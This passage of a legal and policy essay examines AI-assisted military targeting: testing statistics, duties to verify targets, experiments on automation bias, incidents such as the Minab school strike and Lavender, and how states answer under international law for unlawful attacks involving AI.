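After 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. A single failure in those trials would raise this upper bound to about 1.6 percent. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, and lowering it to 0.01 percent about 30,000. Running that many trials is demanding for a force that wants to attack quickly. On a day with 1,000 strikes, such as the first day of the war in Iran, a failure rate of 1 percent would mean about ten errors.

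The bound also holds only for conditions like those in the test. Three hundred video frames of the same parked tank amount to little more than one trial. If the testers showed 270 vehicles by day and 30 at night, the night result rests on 30 trials, and its upper bound is about 9.5 percent. A reviewer who sees only the total could approve the system for night attacks on weak evidence.

AI systems for war are especially hard to test under the right conditions because the enemy tries to defeat them. Buchan mentions that someone could alter a school bus so that software mistakes it for a military transport. The ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, partly because of hacking and deception. Assaad and Dorsey consider it almost impossible to assemble a dataset that covers every aspect of a battlefield, and simulations cannot fully reproduce a battlefield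 either.

Human Rights Watch complains that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it, and that the battlefield has become a testing ground. Combat provides realistic trials, but civilians are harmed when the systems fail, and the results are often unreliable because nobody can establish after a strike whether a person killed was a fighter. If analysts count the person as a fighter because the software had flagged them, the system will look more accurate than it is.

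#### Good results without an explanation

Buchan warns that when developers cannot explain how a system works, even a long record of successfully telling fighters from civilians may be "more luck than judgement". The ICRC takes a harder line on autonomous weapons. It regards using one as "tantamount to blind firing", and therefore unlawful, if the weapon prevents its users from understanding, predicting or explaining its output.

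Taken literally, this would rule out a weapon that behaves predictably for reasons nobody fully understands, which seems too strict. Prediction matters most for the duty to direct a weapon at a military target. But an explanation helps people know when their predictions will stop being reliable. For example, a system may recognise tanks mainly by the tracks they leave in mud. It will pass every test on a muddy training ground but may fail on tarmac. Only someone who knows what the software relies on can write the condition that prohibits its use on roads.

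### Verifying a particular target

Once a system is in use, Article 57 requires whoever plans or decides on a strike to take every feasible step to check that the target is military and that the protocol does not prohibit attacking it. Sari divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information about the target, assessing how reliable that information is, determining the target's legal status, and confirming that the person or object about to be hit is the one the staff assessed.

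Targeting software can gather much of the information about a target and do some of the assessment. The duty to verify still applies to the particular target, so knowing that most visitors to a house are fighters is not enough. In the *Strugar* case, about the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the defence could not rely on an unsupported assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. The judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none.

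The duty to verify a target continues after a person's name is added to an approved list. Britain's military manual requires staff to review target lists constantly as new information arrives. Norway's manual requires soldiers to re-identify a person they have lost sight of. Denmark's manual calls for several types of intelligence about a target, preferably independent of one another.

The law requires attackers to make an effort to verify their targets, but it does not require them to be right. States negotiating the protocol rejected a draft that would have required attackers to "ensure" that their targets were military. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. Under New Zealand's manual, commanders are to consider what reconnaissance they have available, how complete and reliable their information is, and how much risk their troops would run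 to get more. A patrol under fire may therefore do less checking than a headquarters with two days to plan.

#### The reasonable commander

Lawyers judge the decision by asking what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time. An officer who checked carefully but was deceived has not broken the rule. Ignoring an available warning may break it, even if the target turns out to have been lawful. In the *Karadžić* appeal, the judges asked whether the attacker could reasonably have believed that the object contributed to military action.

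States disagree about how sure a commander must be that a target is lawful. Norway requires this to be more likely than not. France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". The United States requires a good-faith belief based on more than "mere speculation". Britain gives a target the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial". The ICRC's commentary on the protocol calls on attackers to seek more information even when they have only "slight doubt", which critics consider unrealistic.

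Sari argues that it is wrong to look for a fixed threshold, because the certainty needed depends on the military advantage and on the harm a mistake would cause. This is a good description of how a sensible officer judges. But a program that lists targets needs a cut-off score, so somebody will choose a number even though the law does not supply one. Unless the commander knows who chose it and why, an engineer may in effect have decided how much doubt the army tolerates.

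### An invented example of mass screening

Suppose an army uses software to screen the phone data of 100,000 people in a city. Of these people, 1,000 are fighters whom the army may lawfully attack. The software finds 90 percent of these fighters and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else.

| | Lawful targets | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 900 | 990 | 1,890 |
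| Not flagged | 100 | 98,010 | 98,110 |

The system classifies 98,910 people correctly, so its supplier could truthfully advertise it as 98.9 percent accurate. But only 900 of the 1,890 people on its list, or 48 percent, are lawful targets. Civilians outnumber fighters in the city by 99 to 1, so the system's small error rate among civilians puts more names on the list than its high success rate among fighters. Testing might not reveal the problem, because a system with this rate of false alarms would still pass 300 trials on civilians without an error about one time in twenty.

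The likelihood that a flag is correct depends on the population as well as the software. If only 100 of the 100,000 people were fighters, the same system would produce 90 correct flags and 999 false ones, so 8 percent of the people flagged would be lawful targets. With 10,000 fighters, the share would be 91 percent. A system that performed well in a military camp may therefore produce mostly false flags in a city, even with the same code.

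The reviewers have to correct the list. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could get through all 1,890 names in 10.5 hours. At ten minutes per name, the work would take 315 hours, or about one eight-hour day for 40 officers. For 90 percent of the remaining names to be lawful targets, the officers would have to reject 890 of the 990 false flags without rejecting any fighters. People tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which would make this even harder.

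Checking the list against an independent source can remove many of the people who are not fighters. Suppose informants' reports confirm 90 percent of the fighters on the list and 5 percent of the others. The army would be left with 810 fighters and about 50 other people, so 94 percent of the remaining names would be lawful targets. But if the software had already used the same reports, this check would repeat old evidence and improve the list much less. This is a good reason for the Danish preference for independent types of intelligence.

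If the army were responding to a sudden attack on its own troops, it might fairly argue that sparing 40 officers isn't feasible. That argument is much weaker for a planned campaign, because the army decided how many people to screen and how quickly to act on the list. It could shorten the list or delay the strikes. Software that frees analysts from collecting data also gives them more time for checking, so it arguably makes more verification feasible.

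### Whether an unexplained score can support a reasonable belief

Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) argues that an operator cannot validate a target without being able to explain why the system recommended it. An officer who sees only a name and a score of 95 out of 100 would be in this position. The operator needs to know what data the system used, roughly how it reached its result and what it tends to get wrong. For example, the system may confuse a civilian carrying a shovel with a fighter carrying a weapon.

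A serious counterargument is that people reasonably rely on many things they can't explain. The handler of an explosives-detection dog may not know what the dog smells, but knows how often its alerts have been right in similar places. Similarly, an officer might reasonably rely on a score if people with that score had nearly always turned out to be fighters.

The officer would need to know what the score means. A score of 95 may only rank one person above another, rather than give a 95 percent probability that the person is a lawful target. In the screening example, a flagged person has a 48 percent probability of being a lawful target, which would fail even Norway's test of more likely than not. The army would also need to have measured the system's performance in this population, under current conditions, and with reliable information about who was a fighter. Armies will rarely have all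 of this for a list of people. A handler can also check a dog's alert by opening the bag, but an officer can't undo a strike if the score turns out to be wrong.

Reasons also give a reviewer something to check. If the software flagged a man because he calls six known fighters every week, an analyst can find out whether he is their commander, brother or doctor. With only a score, the analyst does not know where to start. An unexplained score can therefore justify further investigation and add some weight to other evidence. But the score by itself cannot normally support an attack on a person, because the duty to do everything feasible includes looking for an innocent explanation if there is time.

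### What a reviewer needs

The officer or lawyer who examines a proposed target should have answers to six questions:

- What are the sources, and are they independent of one another?
- How old is each piece of information? At Minab, the record of the school building was about a decade out of date.
- Which version of the model produced the recommendation, and did the lawyers review that version for this use?
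- How often does the system make mistakes about this type of target, in this kind of place?
- What evidence suggests that the target is civilian, and did anyone look for it?
- Can the reviewer refuse or delay the strike without having to prove the software wrong?

The question about contrary evidence is easy to neglect, because software that searches for fighters collects evidence that people are fighters. Evidence that someone is a civilian, such as a teacher's timetable or a hospital's staff list, may never enter the system. Somebody therefore has to be responsible for arguing that the target is civilian. The last question matters because the law places the burden on the attacker. Additional Protocol I presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, so a reviewer who can't tell should be able to reject the target.

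#### The legal adviser

Article 82 of the protocol requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders, "when necessary", for advice on the law of war. It doesn't require a lawyer for every officer or a lawyer's approval for every strike. Under NATO doctrine, targeting staff consult legal advisers while developing targets, well before the commander approves them.

One lawyer could not study all 1,890 files in the example. The lawyer could be more useful by deciding what evidence a file must contain, examining a random sample and reviewing the most doubtful cases. If a quarter of the files in the sample lack an independent source, the commander should stop the whole batch rather than remove only those files.

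This kind of advice is of little use if lawyers are afraid to give it. The campaign group Protect Democracy (2026) argues that the independence of American military lawyers is under significant strain after "politicized removals" of senior officers. Even a lawyer with perfect data about a system's error rates may approve the targets it recommends if the last lawyer who objected lost their job.

### Letting AI give the legal advice

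Armed forces already have chatbots that could do part of a lawyer's work. The University of Amsterdam's *Legaid*, a research project on legal assistants in the military, reports that the US military requires its officers to use a platform called GenAI.mil and that the Dutch have built one called DefGPT. According to the project, commanders could use such systems to look up their state's legal position or get a legal assessment of a planned operation.

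The case for using AI to give legal advice is strongest where the alternative is no advice at all. A small unit at night may have no lawyer within reach, and a chatbot can answer in seconds. It can also apply the same checklist as carefully to the last of 1,890 files as to the first, and it has no career that an unwelcome answer could harm. Wilkins's *Hegseth's New Pentagon AI* reports that, soon after the Pentagon introduced GenAI.mil, the chatbot described an order to kill two survivors of a strike on a boat as "an unambiguously illegal order". The answer was unwelcome to the department that had deployed the system. It is only one answer, though, and it concerned a much simpler legal question than most targeting decisions involve.

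Even if a model knew the law of war as well as a good lawyer does, its advice would depend on the facts it receives. If an officer describes a man as a confirmed fighter, the model will assess the strike on that basis, whereas a lawyer might ask who confirmed it. A model could ask this too, but if the answer comes from the targeting software, the army has only checked that software against itself. An officer can also rephrase the question until the model gives an answer the officer prefers.

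Another objection is that lawyers are responsible for the advice they give. The US Army's rules for its lawyers, in a training handout from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, call for "sensitive professional and moral judgment" on many difficult issues. A lawyer therefore can't simply pass on a chatbot's answer as their own judgment, although the rules do not prove that a machine's advice would be worse. The Army can also discipline lawyers for careless advice, which gives them a personal reason to be careful.

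A model's independence is also less secure than the boat example suggests. Whoever controls a chatbot could change its instructions for every unit overnight, and its users might not notice, whereas a minister who wants more permissive advice from lawyers has to replace them one by one, in public.

These objections suggest using AI only to add legal review. If the model finds a legal problem, the file would go to a lawyer; otherwise it would still get whatever human review it would have had without the model. This would catch many of the errors that tired people miss without letting software clear a strike. False warnings would cause some delay, and commanders would have to resist cutting the number of lawyers when the model seems to be doing well.

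### Records for a later investigation

This scrutiny does not help an investigator who cannot find out what happened. Assaad and Dorsey want developers to build auditability into these systems from the start, since it is hard to add later. The main difficulty is that the software and its data keep changing. If a database replaces the old entry for a building after a strike, and an update replaces the model, nobody can reproduce the recommendation the officer saw.

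An army should therefore save a copy of what was on the officer's screen, along with the underlying data and their dates, the model version, the score and the cut-off. The record should also include the legal advice, any conditions from the weapons review, the name of the person who approved the strike, their reason in a sentence or two, and how long they spent on the decision. Staff should complete the record before the attack, so that they can't adjust the reasons to fit the result.

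For autonomous weapons, investigators also need to know how much the commander had decided at launch. A commander who chose one formation of tanks made a very different decision from one who chose "military vehicles" across a whole province, even if both launched the weapon in the same way. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a paper on civilians who use AI in cyber operations, calls this property "goal-specification granularity". None of the existing technical tools for governing AI that the paper examined log this property, although legal classification depends on it.

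In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out that current protocols can show that an AI agent had technical permission to act, but not under what legal authority it acted or who is responsible for it. They propose registering each AI system to an identified legal person and checking its actions against machine-readable legal terms as it operates. An army could adopt the registration without the checks by refusing to let a system run unless a named officer has accepted responsibility for it. Translating a rule such as proportionality into machine-readable terms would be far harder.

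Records of rejected targets are as important as records of strikes. In the screening example, only 900 of the 1,890 people are lawful targets. If the log shows that officers approved 1,700 names, at least 800 of those approvals were wrong, and an inspector who knows the system's error rates can see that the review is failing without examining any files. Armies have reasons to dislike such logs, because an enemy could steal them and they may embarrass commanders. Armies can restrict access and keep the records secret for a time, though secrecy causes problems when a victim's family goes to court.

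## Evidence on whether human approvers exercise judgement

A log can record who approved a strike and how long they took, but not whether they would have refused if the software had been wrong. Premise 2 of the argument for human command depends on whether approvers would refuse in that case. An approver may accept a wrong output they could have caught, have too little time to check it, or see only the options the machine offers. Psychologists have studied the first of these failures far more than the other two.

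Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead a person to act on wrong advice, such as a label that marks a bus as a troop carrier, or to overlook a danger because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

### Experiments with wrong advice

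*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each participant saw ten aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each one as friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The suggestions were right or wrong at random.

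Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with a suggestion. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent among people with the least background in AI, 25 percent among those with a modest background and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the overconfidence of beginners in many fields. But their measure includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so it doesn't show how often the AI's suggestions led people to wrong answers. They also surveyed members of the public instead of soldiers, and did so in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

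*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) measured how a robot's advice affected people's decisions in simulated missile strikes. The participants, 135 in a university laboratory and 423 online, briefly saw eight images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian, hear the robot's opinion, answer again and decide whether to fire a missile. The robot introduced itself as fallible, and its opinions were in fact random. When it disagreed with participants, they reversed their answers in 58 percent of cases in the laboratory and 67 percent online, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 percent online.

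Participants had no way to check the robot's opinion, and those online rated it as better at the task than themselves, so their deference was less reckless than it looks. If the robot had been right 95 percent of the time, the same deference would have saved simulated lives. Their mistake was to assume without evidence that the robot was competent. When it happened to agree with them, their confidence also rose by about 16 points, although its opinions were random and gave them no information.

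#### What newer work with cadets changed

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough detail to check the AI's answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the comparison group.

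This is the best evidence so far that future officers are less prone to automation bias than the public, but it doesn't establish why. The cadets were better at the task from the start, answering 77 percent of practice questions correctly, compared with 52 percent for the public. The estimate adjusts for this, but participants were not randomly assigned to military training, and the two surveys were three years apart. The cadets were also students taking a short survey for a little course credit, under very different conditions from officers approving strikes through the night.

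The cadets' 8 percent is far below the 58 to 67 percent in Holbrook's experiments. The samples and tasks differ in several ways, but the most likely explanation is that the cadets could compare the aircraft on the screen with a guide, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. If so, an officer looking at clear footage of a tank is like the cadets, while an officer looking at a name and a score is much more like Holbrook's participants.

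Advice can also change how people weigh lives. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US military cadets who worked for three months with either a humanoid robot or a human adviser. In an imaginary war, the cadets then chose between options that traded soldiers' lives against civilians'. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, even at the expense of civilians, 30 cadets changed their choice, including 49 percent of those with a robot adviser and 48 percent of those with a human one. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their choice again.

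The dilemma had no correct answer, so participants who changed their minds were not necessarily making an error. The experiment also had no control group that reconsidered the dilemma without advice. Still, a commander weighing proportionality faces a similar choice. If half of commanders would change their answer depending on which consideration the software puts first, whoever designs the screen partly determines the decision.

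Both experiments with cadets used scripted advice, not the output of a current AI model. The evidence on current models comes mainly from medicine. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used a state-of-the-art language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses. There is also at least one military incident, described in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, September 2026), in which a special operations analyst's chatbot invented a cargo of nuclear weapon components aboard a Chinese-flagged ship.

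### Good advice that people reject

An approver who never trusts the machine is also unsafe. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement. Deferring to the system would have prevented the deaths.

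Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of the easier rounds with AI advice and the public in 45.1 percent, far above the rates for accepting wrong advice. These figures probably overstate how often people rejected advice they needed. The cadets' figure is based on 516 rounds, about as many as all the easier rounds in which they received AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

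Unaided people make many mistakes too. Before they heard from the robot, Holbrook's participants confused enemies and civilians in 28 percent of cases in the laboratory and 35 percent online. The task was artificially hard, so these are not error rates for real soldiers. But an armed force still needs to count the errors a system prevents as well as those it introduces, by comparing the same people with and without the system on the same targets.

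### Too little time and too few options

More time helps only if the approver can use it to learn something. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, participants had less time and saw less of the aircraft, and they were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers after AI advice. The design doesn't separate the effect of having less time from the effect of the poorer view. Holbrook's participants could look at the unmarked image for as long as they liked but still deferred to an adviser whose advice was random, because the image no longer contained the information they needed.

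Fatigue may do as much harm as a short deadline. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports an experiment on detecting undersea threats in which tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. Automatic cues did not improve detection even at times of day when participants were alert. An officer on a long shift may therefore be more confident than a rested one when approving a wrong target, and a log would record only the approval.

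The third failure is harder to see, because an approver can judge every option on the screen well and still miss a better one that isn't shown. Suppose software offers three aircraft for a strike beside a school. The officer may pick the one with the smallest bomb, although it would be better to wait until the pupils have gone home. The aircraft experiments can't detect this mistake, because they gave people only two answers to choose from, one of which was always right.

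A 2019 raid in Syria shows how software can direct people's attention to a possible target. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed near the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi while US forces were attacking it. The ground commander called in an attack on the vehicle, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

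Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and a person decided to attack it, so this was not simply a case of accepting a wrong output. But without the detection, the commander would probably not have considered the vehicle. An accurate system can therefore lead people to make more lethal decisions under pressure, and so to get more of them wrong.

### The Patriot shootings

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in separate incidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They also write that an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made it easier for human and machine errors to cascade.

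Their account is a short summary that cites, among other sources, a British defence ministry report on one of the aircraft, a Tornado. It supports the claim that a crew can be present, with formal power to intervene, and still fail to prevent a machine's error. It is weaker evidence that the crews' own trust in the system was the main cause, because the organisation may have taught them to leave it in automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues similarly place the fault with senior officers, rather than with an operator's bias, when procedures require people to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants.

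### What the Lavender reports establish

Anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told journalists in 2024 that officers approved human targets in about 20 seconds. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Neither side has published the logs that could settle the dispute.

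Later publications can make the evidence look stronger than it is. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, presents the 20-second approvals as a documented case, but it repeats accounts from 2024 without confirming them. In a footnote citing a *Washington Post* investigation, Kahn and colleagues instead write that the early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted.

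The two versions can be reconciled. If commanders decided that a certain level of confidence was good enough, officers had little reason to spend longer than 20 seconds on a name. In that case commanders did exercise judgement, but only about how much error to tolerate in general, before anyone looked at the individual. That may explain the quick approvals without automation bias, but the person on the list is no better protected than if automation bias were the cause.

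### Minab after the first reports

Accounts of the strike on the school in Minab have changed since March 2026, when the US military opened a formal investigation. The New York Times (2026) reported at the time that officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that a common human mistake was more likely. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* added that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

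Two later reports suggest different failures in how people used the software. In July three sources told CNN that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings in the Pentagon's target-development platform to re-verify old intelligence, a claim relayed in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In September officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too much on Maven. According to Torpey's summary, they expected the system to flag stale records, though it is unclear why. Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven returned it as a recommended target for the first day.

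CNN's sources describe people overriding a correct warning from a machine, while Bloomberg's describe people taking the absence of a warning as reassurance. Both accounts could be true of different people or different parts of the system. The two problems need different remedies, because adding another alert would do little for officials who already ignore alerts.

Torpey also lists failures that began long before anyone approved the target. An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but logged them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database. The military's teams for preventing civilian harm had shrunk by about 90 percent, and Central Command's had gone from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the site before the strike. The pace of the first day's strikes also left less time to confirm targets further. An approver who saw only the target folder would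 have seen a military compound, however long they studied it. But the school had a website and appeared on Google Maps, so a short search outside the system could have revealed it.

The evidence for overreliance on Maven is therefore stronger than it was in March, but it still comes from unnamed officials describing a report that outsiders cannot read. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that there was no evidence its software was at fault and that it was not responsible for the underlying data. Palantir has a commercial interest in saying so, and officials may prefer to blame a supplier or a colleague.

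The main official finding made public is from a United Nations fact-finding mission, which in September found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and that its failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". The mission put the death toll at 157, somewhat below earlier counts. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold its own report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The report was still unpublished on 23 October, when the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He is probably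 right, but a human could have made the final decision under every account above, including the one in which nobody questioned the recommendation.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

#### Training

The comparison between cadets and the public suggests that training may help, but doesn't prove it. A study of 27 radiologists shows the limits of expertise more clearly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, reports that Dratsch and colleagues had the radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced readers fell from 80 to 20 percent. The accuracy of the most experienced fell less, from 82 to 46 percent, but they still got most of those cases wrong.

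Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Training that shows officers only correct outputs could therefore make them worse approvers. It should include realistic errors, and instructors should measure whether officers catch them without rejecting correct recommendations more often.

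#### Uncertainty displays

A general warning that an adviser can be wrong seems to have little effect. Holbrook's robot told people that it was fallible, and most still deferred to it when it disagreed with them. More specific information had a mixed effect in the aircraft experiments, which described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases with the tested adviser and 4.6 percent with the one still in testing. Among the young, educated members of the public, the figures were nearly the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent.

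Cadets paid attention to the label, which is useful only if the label is true. In the experiment, both kinds of adviser gave right and wrong advice at random, so the label was uninformative. A military supplier that describes its product as extensively tested could influence approvers in the same way without improving the software. Neither experiment tested a display showing how uncertain the system is about a particular target, which is what an approver most needs to know.

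#### Reasons and deliberation

Holbrook and colleagues propose making people think before they receive the AI's advice, or giving the advice only on request. They cite research in which such measures reduced overtrust, but the participants in that research were planning healthy meals. Their own experiments suggest that thinking first may not be enough, because participants had to commit to an answer before the robot spoke and most still abandoned it when the robot disagreed.

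Requiring written reasons may also fail to ensure independent judgement. Tossell's cadets had to explain their choices after each piece of advice, yet almost half changed their choice after the first piece. Several repeated the adviser's argument, such as that an option had the fewest total deaths. The study had no comparison group that gave no written reasons, so explanations may have helped somewhat. But an officer can easily copy a reason from the screen. It would be better to require officers to cite one piece of evidence that the software did not use.

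#### A second reviewer

None of these experiments tested a second reviewer, but a simple calculation shows how much one could help. Suppose each officer accepts 8.3 percent of wrong recommendations, as the cadets did. If both must approve and they err independently, together they accept 0.083², or about 0.7 percent. If the second officer follows the first, the rate stays at 8.3 percent. The second officer should therefore record a judgement before seeing the first officer's, and preferably work from different sources.

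Requiring both officers to approve also blocks more sound recommendations. If each officer independently rejects 10 percent of them, the share rejected rises from 10 to 19 percent. That may be acceptable for a planned strike on a building but not for defence against an incoming missile.

After Minab, Palantir added software that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. The software could provide a second check that isn't affected by fatigue, but nobody has published how many errors it misses. It may also encourage people to expect that the system will warn them if anything is wrong, an expectation that apparently misled staff at Central Command.

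#### A cap on approvals

A cap addresses the shortage of time most directly, but it requires more officers or fewer targets. These experiments did not test caps either, and Holbrook's results suggest that ten minutes with an unexplained score may be little better than 20 seconds. A cap is likely to help only if the officer can open the underlying evidence and is free to search beyond it.

An army that inserts false proposals into its officers' queues during exercises could test a cap with little extra work. It would impose the cap on half of the officers, chosen at random, and compare how many wrong and right targets each group rejects. It could test second reviewers and written reasons the same way. An army that refuses to run such trials has little basis for claiming that its approvers exercise judgement.

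## How a state answers for an unlawful attack involving AI

When an officer approves an AI's wrong recommendation and civilians die, the state that carried out the attack may owe reparation, whatever happens to the officer. Premise 3 of the argument for human command is therefore mostly wrong in law about states. It holds that nobody can answer for an attack unless a person with authority understands it and can change it. In practice, states often avoid answering for attacks, but mainly for reasons that have little to do with how much the AI decided.

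The basic rules are in a set of articles by the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but lawyers widely regard them as customary law. A state is responsible for conduct that counts as its own (attribution) and violates one of its obligations (breach), unless it has a recognised excuse. A responsible state must make reparation.

Suppose an army's targeting software labels a building as a barracks from nine-year-old images. The building has been a school for eight years. An officer approves the recommendation, and a missile kills 40 pupils. The case resembles the strike on Minab, except that nobody disputes the facts here.

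### Attribution, with and without an officer

Article 4 of the commission's text makes the conduct of any state organ, including the armed forces, an act of the state, whatever the organ's position. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I likewise makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". The state is responsible under Article 7 of the commission's text even if the officer disobeyed instructions, for example by skipping a check of recent images that standing orders required.

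Articles 5 and 8 extend attribution to people outside the armed forces. Article 5 covers those whom the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, which could include a contractor who runs part of a targeting cell. Article 8 covers private groups that act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The threshold is high. In the *Nicaragua* case, the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support for the contra rebels, but not for everything they did. A government that gives its targeting software to a friendly militia would therefore not automatically be responsible for the militia's strikes.

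The system might instead launch the missile itself, without the officer. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) considers a similar case, in which villagers flee an attack at night, carrying machetes for protection, and an autonomous gun at a nearby base misidentifies them as attackers and fires. Pacholska attributes the killing to the state because the commander who chose to use the gun is an organ of the state. By the same reasoning, the attack on the school would still be the state's act, because someone in its forces put the system into operation.

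Boutin (2022), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, sets a stricter test, arguing that attribution requires human conduct that helped to cause the breach. An operator who approves a system's suggestions without any real capacity to assess them may not meet this test, in which case the relevant conduct is the decision to adopt or deploy the system. Pacholska denies that state responsibility depends on causation.

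Both conclude that the state is responsible. Removing the officer does not change that, but it can make a breach harder to prove. Investigators can no longer ask what an officer could have checked that morning, and may instead have to find out what ministers, testers and commanders knew when they chose the system, perhaps years earlier.

Pacholska and Boutin also consider a future machine that changes its own rules of operation. Pacholska suggests treating it as an agent of the state, partly because it seems unfair to put a commander on trial when a weapon that had passed its tests malfunctions. Boutin thinks this is possible but objects that it implies machines have legal or moral standing. Armies do not need this solution for now, because a person still decides to deploy each weapon.

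### Whether an honest mistake is a breach

The strike on the school may have violated two duties, distinction and precautions. States and scholars disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake violates the duty of distinction. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, treats distinction as an objective duty, so the target must actually be military. Supporters of this view point out that the treaty requires intent for the grave breach of attacking civilians but does not mention intent in the basic rule.

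On the opposing view, "directing" an attack against civilians implies some intent to hit civilians, and an attacker who reasonably believes they are soldiers lacks that intent. Pacholska finds support for this view in the positions of Israel, New Zealand and the United States, and in two decisions. In 2005 the commission that settled claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property. It found no breach, because the evidence did not suggest that Eritrea had intended to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully. In a 2017 case about arms sales to Saudi Arabia, the English High Court wrote that the principle of distinction prohibits "intentional attacks against civilians".

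This is thin support. The claims commission listed both deliberate and indiscriminate attacks as examples of unlawful conduct, so it did not make intent the only test. The High Court's remark may not have been necessary to its decision. Pacholska calls the position "defensible", which seems right, but a court could still reject it.

In the school example, the state is in breach on either view, because it also had to do everything feasible to verify the target, and an officer who could easily have looked at a recent image cannot call the mistake reasonable. Just Security argues that years-old data is difficult to reconcile with the duty to verify when the target is a fixed building and ordinary satellite images show its civilian use. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about Minab.

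The outcome would be less certain if analysts had checked that week's images and the building had been a barracks until the night before, when the soldiers left and children fleeing a flood moved in. If nobody could feasibly have discovered the change, the state met its duty to take precautions. On the objective view it still violated distinction, but on the other view it committed no breach and owes nothing, even though nobody disputes that its missile killed the children. Pacholska stresses that this gap existed before AI. The result is the same whether the false information came from software or a human sentry, provided the commander took every feasible step to verify it.

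AI complicates the idea of a reasonable mistake when the army knows the system's error rate. Commanders can then predict roughly how many strikes will be wrong, but not which ones. Each error may look like an unavoidable accident, so lawyers who examine only one strike at a time could excuse a campaign whose planners expected that many errors.

#### A software fault that the army knew about

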